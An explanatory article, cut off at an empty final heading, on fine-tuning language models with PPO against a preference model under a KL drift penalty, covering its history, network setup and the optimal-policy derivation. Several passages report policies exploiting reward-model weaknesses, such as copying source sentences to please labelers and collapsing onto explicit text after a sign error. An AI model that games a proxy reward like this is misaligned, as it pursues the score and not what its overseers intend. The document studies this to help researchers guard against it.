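# Fine-tuning a language model with PPO against a preference model and a penalty on drift

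## What the procedure does and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its output rather than on examples for it to imitate. In the form that became standard for language models, developers copy an existing model and have the copy respond to a large set of prompts. A second network, trained on human comparisons to predict what kind of response people tend to prefer, scores each response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the copy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable, while a penalty on drift keeps the copy close to the original model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts the method as one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

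RLHF is useful because it is hard to write down what makes text good. Ordinary training raises the probability of human-written text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that this objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate bad human examples as well as good ones. People who couldn't write a formula for a good summary can still read two summaries and pick the better one. RLHF turns a limited number of these choices into a score that a computer can apply to millions of responses.

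### One prompt through the loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a situation. A language model fits that definition, since the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Researchers therefore call the copy of the model that they train the policy, and the original the initial model.

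Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a child why the sky is blue." The policy generates a response, perhaps eighty tokens long. Given the prompt and the complete response, the preference model returns a single number, the preference score. The preference model learned earlier to predict the choices people made when comparing other responses, and no person reads the new response at this stage.

The initial model, whose parameters stay frozen throughout, then receives the same eighty tokens and returns the probability it would have assigned to each token the policy chose, without generating a response of its own. Hugging Face's introductory guide, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, clarifies this in a technical note because its diagram makes it look as if both models generate text for the prompt. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the same text measures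 only how the models differ. Comparing separately generated responses would mix drift with chance, since even a single model sampled twice will usually produce two different texts.

We calculate drift from these probabilities. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the initial model gave it 0.10, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1. If the policy gave another token 0.05 and the initial model gave it 0.10, the logarithm is about −0.7. The sum over all eighty tokens is the log-ratio for the whole response. Its average over many responses sampled from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the initial model. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7. A single response can have a negative log-ratio, but the average cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.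 The divergence is zero at the start of training because the policy is an exact copy of the initial model.

Training subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the preference score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at each token. Training includes the penalty because the preference model only approximates human judgement and was fitted to a limited range of text. Hugging Face's guide warns that without the penalty the policy can start to produce gibberish that earns a high score.

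PPO then updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowering the probability of the others. It also limits how far one batch of responses can usefully move the policy. The updated policy generates responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats with this new batch.

### The four networks

A fourth network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between that prediction and what followed is the basis of the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better or worse than expected a chosen token was.

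| Network | Other common name | What it does with one prompt | Does PPO training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | actor | Generates the response | Yes |
| Initial model | reference model | Assigns probabilities to the tokens of the policy's response | No |
| Preference model | reward model | Returns one number for the prompt and the complete response | No |
| Value model | critic | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |

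The preference model and the value model are easy to confuse, since both take in text and return numbers. The preference model stands in for the human judges and scores a finished response. The value model predicts the total reward from a partial response, and it has to keep learning because the policy keeps changing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the online edition of his book, notes that the reinforcement-learning stage at its simplest needs only a policy, a reward model, and a frozen copy of the starting policy for the penalty. PPO adds the value model, which is usually another large language model and so takes up much more memory. After training, users receive only the policy.

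### Two lines of work that met in 2019

The penalty on drift is older than the use of human preferences with language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward but is penalised for departing from a prior behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to fine-tuning pretrained networks. They trained a recurrent neural network on melodies, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and trained a second network to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the copy. Earlier work had used reinforcement learning to improve pretrained sequence models, but the training overwrote what the models had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge because a few hand-written rules cannot capture what makes a melody good. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing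 than those of the original network. The same method, applied to strings that encode molecules, produced a higher percentage of valid ones.

Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied KL control to open-ended conversation. Their reward came indirectly from people, computed from signals such as the sentiment of users' replies to a chatbot and the length of the conversation. They trained on a fixed set of recorded conversations before testing the models on live users. Both papers used variants of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for every possible next token, so later work adopted their penalty but not their training algorithm.

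The learned preference score has a separate origin, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that looked better. A network learned to predict these choices, and the agent maximised the network's output. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which no ready-made reward function existed. These experiments didn't use a pretrained model, so there was no initial model to stay near. Instead, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, and found that this kept it from exploiting weaknesses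 in the learned reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and used a copy of it as the policy. They trained a reward model on human choices, explicitly adopted the KL penalty from Jaques, and optimised the policy with PPO. The procedure now included the roles of all four networks, although the value function did not yet have its own parameters.

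The simplest task was to continue an excerpt from a book in a given style, either positive in sentiment or physically descriptive. The policy received 32 to 64 tokens of text and added 24 more. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of each excerpt, and 5,000 of these comparisons were enough to train the preference model. PPO then ran on two million continuations. In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the fine-tuned model to the initial one for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. The initial model had already been trained in the ordinary way on the same collection of books, so these figures measure what the preference training added. Quadrupling the number of comparisons to 20,000 did not clearly improve the results. On the sentiment task, labelers also preferred the fine-tuned model in 77% of cases to one trained against an automatic classifier of product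 reviews. This supports the premise that human comparisons contain information that a ready-made proxy lacks.

For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is about 0.4 nats per token, so a typical token in the policy's text was roughly one and a half times as probable under the policy as under the initial model. This modest shift at each token was enough to change the character of the text.

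Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 human labels, the policy learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the source, to the trained model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The optimisation had worked, but it targeted the labelers' preferences, which differed from the researchers' idea of quality. On the Reddit task, labelers chose the same summary out of four as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers and 25% expected by chance.

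### From summaries to instructions

Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit task the following year and put much of their effort into the human data. Ziegler's group had retrained the preference model repeatedly while PPO was running, which made label quality hard to control. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the model between batches. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

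The rest of the design is close to what later became standard. The policy started as a GPT-3-style model, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate human-written summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The same SFT model was the reference for the KL penalty. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers released a dataset of more than 64,000 comparisons. The value model became a network entirely separate from the policy.

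In the main result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The two models were each compared with the references rather than with each other, but the gap is wide. The references were Reddit users' own summaries, and the supervised models had trained on them. The policy surpassed them, which is hard to do by imitation. Part of the advantage comes from length, since the trained policies wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their preference rate against the references by about five percentage points, but labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

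Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved the procedure from one task to nearly anything that a customer might type. The resulting models, InstructGPT, came from GPT-3 in three steps that many later descriptions of RLHF repeat:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some submitted by users of OpenAI's programming interface.
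2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, and a preference model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings. This dataset had 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO trained the supervised model against the preference model on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty at each token. This step needed no human labels.

Labelers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Those differences include improvements from the supervised step, so comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model alone is a better measure of the third step, PPO. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in that comparison about 73% of the time.

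Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 rather than for an instruction-following model. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the models were aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general. Training for the published InstructGPT models also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates to limit drops in performance on standard language benchmarks, but this made little difference to the labelers' preferences.

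The third step took the most computing. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites figures from the InstructGPT work of 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO with the added text prediction, about twelve times as much. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures exclude other resources used in post-training.

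### Where the method stands in 2026

PPO dominated the first generation of large RLHF systems. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes this to PPO's ability to use a learned reward while controlling drift. Lambert writes in his chapter on reinforcement learning that it was "largely known" that ChatGPT used a variant of PPO, and that many early efforts elsewhere built on that.

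Published recipes have since moved away from the InstructGPT pattern, as *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes. In 2022 and 2023, they followed one pipeline: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Meta still followed it for Llama 2 in July 2023, running several rounds of PPO against two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A year later, for Llama 3, Meta used its preference model only to select good responses for further supervised training. DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central again with R1 in January 2025, but mostly used rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Several open recipes of 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their abilities into one.

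Preference models are still used. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the Interconnects discussion that accompanied the survey, Lambert said that, as far as is openly known, reward models still exist but are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning. Timbers added that developers now tend to include preferences somewhere in the reward of a larger reinforcement-learning stage. Lambert also writes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

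Outsiders cannot easily establish how far this holds for the most capable closed models. Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 as using many stages of RLHF, without naming an algorithm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, found companies most opaque about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. Without details of the data and compute, an outsider cannot work out how much of a model's training was optimized against a preference model.

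Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, disclose more, but not everything. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, compared the technical reports of 13 such models, each with at least 100 billion parameters, with the code of seven open-source training frameworks. Thirteen recent techniques each appear in at least three of the frameworks, and the reports together mention eight of them. The developers may have used techniques that their reports omit. Pan also covers TRL, an established library whose selectable losses are those of GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value model. TRL sets the coefficient of the KL penalty to zero by default, so users who want the drift penalty must now switch it on.

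Detailed accounts of PPO against a preference model now come mostly from research papers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a run on verl, one of the frameworks in Pan's study, and gives the source of the prompts, the learning rates of the policy and the value model, and the KL coefficient of 0.001. Unlike the classic design, which deducts the penalty from the reward, this run included it as a separate term in the training loss. The researchers then scored the policy with a different preference model, whose training data overlapped little with that of the model used in PPO.

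## Preparing the policy, the preference model and the value model

Before PPO can start, developers need a model to copy as the initial policy, a trained preference model, and starting parameters for the value model. They choose these in that order, and the early choices constrain the later ones because the networks usually come from the same family of pretrained models and the value model often starts as a copy of the preference model.

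### Which model to copy

The policy can start as a raw pretrained model or one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates, so it can strengthen a behaviour only if the starting model already sometimes produces it. The drift penalty also favours the starting model's style.

Ziegler and colleagues compared two starting points for PPO on their summarisation tasks, raw GPT-2 and a copy of GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate the reference summaries. Each run used 60,000 human labels. They measured ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. They also read 30 summaries per model on each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported.

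| Model | Average ROUGE, Reddit | Average ROUGE, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-2 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT only | 11.9 | 31.1 | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PPO from raw GPT-2 | 11.2 | 28.7 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| PPO from the SFT model | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The policy that started from raw GPT-2 copied most of its sentences. Starting from the SFT model cut the share of copied sentences to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. It also gave the best ROUGE scores, but the paraphrases often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training reinforced raw GPT-2's occasional copying because the copied sentences were accurate and labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

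Labelers preferred the policy that started from the raw model to the one that started from the SFT model for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, but this may be due more to their suspected habit of checking for copying than to the quality of the summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues started from an SFT model and supervised their labelers closely, PPO did not push the policy towards copying nearly as much. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's Reddit summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% for the SFT model and 61% for the pretrained model of the same size. They also used bigger models, so the improvement is not due to the labels alone.

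Among SFT models, the exact choice seems to matter less. Ouyang and colleagues tried starting models that had made one or two passes over the human demonstrations, with 0%, 10% or 50% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Judged by labelers' ratings after PPO, only the setting with 10% stood out. They adopted it, with two passes, while noting that PPO's performance did not seem sensitive to the choice. (This is separate from the text they mixed into the PPO updates.)

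The SFT baseline was a separate model, trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass, but its preference score and human ratings kept improving. The best SFT model to release may therefore not be the best one to start PPO from, plausibly because the longer training concentrates probability on fewer alternatives and leaves PPO less variety to select from. Labelers' 73% preference for InstructGPT over the supervised model was measured against this longer-trained baseline, not the model PPO started from.

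### How the preference model learns from comparisons

Developers build a preference model by replacing a language model's final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. They read the number at the last token, when the network has processed the whole response. Stiennon and colleagues started from their SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model. The new layer begins with random parameters. Stiennon and colleagues found that these initial values and the order of the data both affected the outcome, so they trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the model that did best on held-out comparisons.

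Each training example contains a prompt x, two responses, and a record of which one a person chose. If r(x, y) is the preference score of response y, the loss for one comparison is:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the predicted probability that a person would choose the first response over the second. The difference is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue score 1.5 and 1.0. The difference of 0.5 gives odds of e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, and a probability of 62%. The loss is 0.47 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring explanation and 0.97 if the labeler chose the other, in which case the update narrows the gap between the scores. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a difference of zero to 50%.

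The formula generalises to more than two options. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labelers picked the best of four responses, divided e^score for the chosen response by the sum of e^score over all four, and took the logarithm. The sign is worth checking before copying these formulas into code, because Ziegler's group printed their loss without its minus sign, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) also omitted it when it first stated the pairwise version. Minimising either expression as printed would teach the network to predict the responses that people rejected. Zheng's group also trained their preference model on a second task, predicting the text of the preferred response token by token.

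A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the InstructGPT labelers, who ranked between four and nine responses, produced between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each response could appear in K−1 separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same update, which also let the network process each response only once per pass. Even then, a second pass caused overfitting, but changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

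In a cross-validation test, their preference models predicted 72% of choices by labelers whose comparisons were in the training data, and 70% of choices by other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model could not do much better at predicting individual choices. A preference model this accurate still disagrees with a given person more than a quarter of the time, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

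### Shifting and scaling the scores

The preference model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so training does not determine which responses score zero. Adding 10 to every score, for example, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. A positive score then means the preference model rates a response above the average human-written one.

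The shift does not change which policy is best, since every response gains or loses the same amount, but it matters in practice because developers often combine the score with fixed rewards. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations with a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and gave any continuation without one a reward of −1. This works as a penalty when scores average zero, but if they had averaged −5, −1 would have been well above the average and PPO would have trained the policy to leave out the full stop. An arbitrary offset can also make the value model's early predictions far too low or too high. If they start near zero while the scores lie around 10, nearly every token in the first batches looks far better than expected.

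Under the loss, a score difference of 1 always stands for odds of e to 1, but preference models that make more confident predictions spread their scores more widely. Doubling every score has the same effect on the trade-off with drift as halving β. This was a pressing problem for Ziegler and colleagues, who retrained their preference model 19 times during a PPO run. To keep the scale consistent, they rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over responses from the initial model.

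After rescaling, the difference between two scores no longer gives the odds directly. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, a raw difference of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Putting 0.25 into σ would give 56% instead of the correct 62%. Developers who want to recover the probabilities need to keep the scaling factor.

### How large the preference model should be

The preference model can differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter preference model for all their policies, including the 175-billion-parameter one. A 175-billion-parameter preference model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. PPO would also have needed much more compute with a preference model and a value model of that size. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter preference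 models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

Larger preference models seem to judge somewhat better. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve existing summaries, then tested whether the preference models favoured the edited versions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 81% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 84%, compared with 86% for people who did not know which version had been edited. But the larger model did worse at choosing between a post's title and the same title written twice. It preferred the single title in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

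It is less clear that a preference model with better judgement produces a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against preference models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one preference model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 synthetic comparisons, and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. The table gives each preference model's score on RewardBench, which tests preference models directly, followed by the results of the policy trained against that model.

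| Preference model | RewardBench | Maths accuracy (GSM) | Win rate on instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | Average of all policy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger preference model raised the policy's accuracy in maths by five points but its overall average by only 0.6. With the mixture, maths barely improved, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by about six points. The preference model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The larger models did judge responses better. When Ivison and colleagues used the UltraFeedback models to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model, without PPO, the larger one improved the average by 10.3 points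 and the smaller one by 5.8, but little of that advantage carried over to the policy trained with PPO.

Zheng and colleagues write that the quality of the preference model directly determines the upper bound of the policy. Even if this is true, it may have little practical effect if a typical PPO run stops well short of that bound. On this evidence, a preference model smaller than the policy is a reasonable default. A larger one is worth the extra compute if a trial on the intended task shows a gain, which a better RewardBench score is not enough to establish.

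### Starting the value model

Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both policy and value function. This design is riskiest at the start of training, when the value predictions are poor and correcting them takes large updates that also change the parameters used to generate text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model entirely separate parameters so that it would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. When they compared the two designs, separate networks achieved clearly higher reward, but they did not measure human preference. Some of the gain may have come from a better starting point for the value model, which separate networks also allow.

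The preference model is the better starting point for the value model. At the last token of a response, there is little left to predict except the preference score, which a copy of the preference model already computes. Ouyang and colleagues also started their value model from the preference model, so both had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion.

The copy is less reliable earlier in the response. The preference model learned from complete responses, so it was not trained to predict the final score partway through, at the tenth token of eighty, say. Developers can correct this with a warm-up, in which they freeze the policy for the first steps (50, for example) and update only the value model. The frozen policy keeps producing the same kind of response, so the value model has a fixed target to learn.

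Without the warm-up, PPO can strengthen an ordinary response and weaken a good one. Suppose that responses to an easy prompt usually score about 1, responses to a hard prompt usually score about −1, and an untrained value model predicts 0 for both. An ordinary response to the easy prompt then scores above the prediction, with an advantage of about 1, so PPO strengthens it. An unusually good response to the hard prompt, with a score of −0.5, falls below the prediction and has an advantage of −0.5, so PPO weakens it. Once the value model has learned to predict 1 and −1, the ordinary response has an advantage near zero and the good one has an advantage of 0.5.

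### Why the policy and the preference model need separate networks

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share a network between the policy and the preference model, which both start from the same language model, but could not make it work. Sharing would have saved computation. They also hoped that if the preference model learned from the policy's training too, it might stay strong enough to keep the policy from exploiting it.

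The policy and the preference model could not share a network because their amounts of training data were too different. The preference model had at most 60,000 human labels, while the policy had two million episodes, each a prompt with a generated response, or about 33 episodes per label. With one pass over the labels, a shared network would lose its ability to judge responses over so many policy updates, and repeated passes would overfit the labels. The networks therefore stayed separate. Each time the preference model was retrained, it started again from the initial model with a fresh output layer, not from the current policy.

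### Checks before the first update

At step 0, the log-ratio between the policy and the initial model should be zero at every token, apart from rounding error. Checking individual tokens is better than checking the average, where positive and negative errors can cancel. Dropout is a common cause of non-zero values. It switches off random parts of a network during training, so even identical models give different probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues used dropout in their SFT baseline, and Ziegler and colleagues turned it off for PPO.

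A mismatch in temperature has a similar effect. Temperature is the number a program divides the model's raw outputs by before converting them to probabilities, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Ziegler's group wanted a temperature of 0.7 for Reddit summaries and 0.5 for news. They built the division into the initial model so that the policy used the same temperature and the two models remained comparable.

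The preference model needs testing inside the PPO code, with the prompt format and length cut-off that training will use. If the developers shifted the scores so that the reference responses average zero, the test should reproduce that average. It also helps to test pairs in which one response is obviously better. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger preference model favoured the original 97% of the time. If the value model is a copy of the preference model, its prediction at the last token should equal the preference score. A constant gap suggests that the code applied the shift to only one of the networks.

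It also helps to record how the policy behaves before PPO changes it. Zheng and colleagues found that response length, KL divergence and perplexity (roughly, how many equally likely tokens the policy is choosing between) are better indicators of training stability than the reward or the loss. These measurements are easier to interpret with a starting value for comparison.

Zero drift at the start of training cannot reveal an error in the sign of the penalty, because the penalty is then zero with either sign. Developers can test the signs by calculating the total reward from made-up numbers. A higher preference score should raise the total, and a positive log-ratio should lower it. Ziegler and colleagues encountered a sign error when a change to their code reversed both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the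 policy kept writing fluent text while training pushed it toward the lowest possible scores. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

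## How the preference score and the drift penalty combine

PPO needs a single number to raise, so training folds the preference score and the drift penalty into one reward. For a prompt x and a response y, Ziegler and colleagues defined it as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the preference score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability under the initial model. The logarithm is the response's log-ratio, summed over its tokens. Averaging R over the training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy gives the objective:

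J(π) = average preference score − β × KL(π, ρ)

Unlike an ordinary reward, R depends on the policy being trained. Suppose a response's preference score stays at 3, β is 1, and the initial model writes that response once in 100 attempts. At the start of training, the log-ratio is zero and R is 3. Once the policy writes the response 15 times in 100, the log-ratio is about 2.7 and R has dropped to 0.3. If the policy wrote nothing else, R would be −1.6. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that a reward that changes with the policy falls outside standard reinforcement learning. This dependence also makes the objective self-limiting, since each further increase in a response's probability lowers its R.

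### Deriving the best possible policy

If a policy could assign any probabilities, one particular assignment would maximise J. Zhao (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. The short calculation below finds the same assignment for a single prompt, so the notation omits x.

1. Write the objective as a sum over all possible responses: J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))]. The probabilities π(y) must add up to 1.
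2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of one response. The result, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) − β, is the gain from giving that response slightly more probability.
3. Extra probability for one response has to come from another. At the best policy the gain is therefore equal for all responses, because otherwise a transfer from a low-gain response to a high-gain one would raise J. So r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) = c, with the same constant c for every y.
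4. Solve for the probability: π(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−c/β).
5. The last factor is the same for every response, so the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes it. It equals 1/Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The best policy is therefore:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probabilities are the initial model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then rescaled so they sum to 1. The left side of the equation in step 3 is R, so every response has the same combined reward under this policy, β ln Z. High-scoring responses are enough more likely than they were under the initial model that the drift penalty cancels their higher scores.

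Substituting π\* back into the objective confirms that π\* maximizes it. For any policy π, J(π) falls short of β ln Z by β × KL(π, π\*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states in full. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so no other policy does as well.

The derivation assumes that the initial model gives every response some probability. A response with ρ(y) = 0 would carry an infinite penalty, and no score could bring it in. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but Zhao notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small, and treats the result as an idealised calculation that explains the objective, since nobody can list all the responses. (DPO, a simpler method that trains directly on comparisons, starts from the same optimum.)

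### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The initial model gives an ordinary one a probability of 0.90, a better one 0.09 and an excellent one 0.01. Their preference scores are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, and dividing these by their sum, 1.346, gives the new probabilities 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

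| β | Ordinary (score 0) | Better (score 1) | Excellent (score 3) | Average score | KL from the initial model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 | 4.57 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

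Halving β from 1 to 0.5 turns the excellent response from the least likely of the three into the most likely, because it squares every factor. The factor for a score of 3 rises from about 20 to about 403. The excellent response starts out 90 times less probable than the ordinary one, so it becomes the more likely of the two when its factor exceeds 90, which happens when β falls below about 0.67. In general, a response needs a score advantage of about 2.3β to overcome each tenfold disadvantage in initial probability, so a weaker penalty makes it easier for a rare response with a high score to dominate.

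As β falls, the better response first becomes more probable and then less probable. A response becomes more probable than it was under the initial model only if its score exceeds β ln Z, which is 0.30 at β = 1 and 1.85 at β = 0.25. The better response scores 1, which is above the first threshold but below the second. Under a weak penalty, the excellent response therefore takes probability from the better one, even though the preference model rates the better one above the usual output.

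This arithmetic doesn't depend on the scores being right. If the third response were bad and the preference model had mistakenly scored it at 3, it would gain exactly as much probability. Whether the penalty prevents such exploitation in practice is an empirical question.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of probability that the best option receives under the optimum. If that option has initial probability p and leads every other option by at least Δ points, its share is at least p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−Δ/β)). With p = 0.01, Δ = 2 and β = 0.25, the bound guarantees 97%, and the true figure in the table is 99.6%. The paper applies the bound to strategies, meaning groups of responses that solve a problem in the same way. The three-response example is also more realistic if each response is read as a strategy. A particular response of eighty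 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴², so training never samples it twice, but it can sample the same kind of response often.

Under this formula, the optimum gives every option some probability if the initial model does, but that probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.25, only about four samples in a thousand would be anything other than the excellent response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the non-zero probabilities that the policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs, but they don't rule that out.

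Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities because they are multiplied by the same factor. If the initial model writes one of two answers with equal scores a hundred times as often as the other, the best policy does too. *SAGE* (2026), which studies tasks where an answer scores either 0 or 1, describes how this multiplication sharpens the peaks around kinds of solution that were already likely and keeps unlikely ones suppressed. Every correct answer on such tasks has the same score, so the objective does not reward an unusual correct solution more than a common one.

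### What the penalty is for

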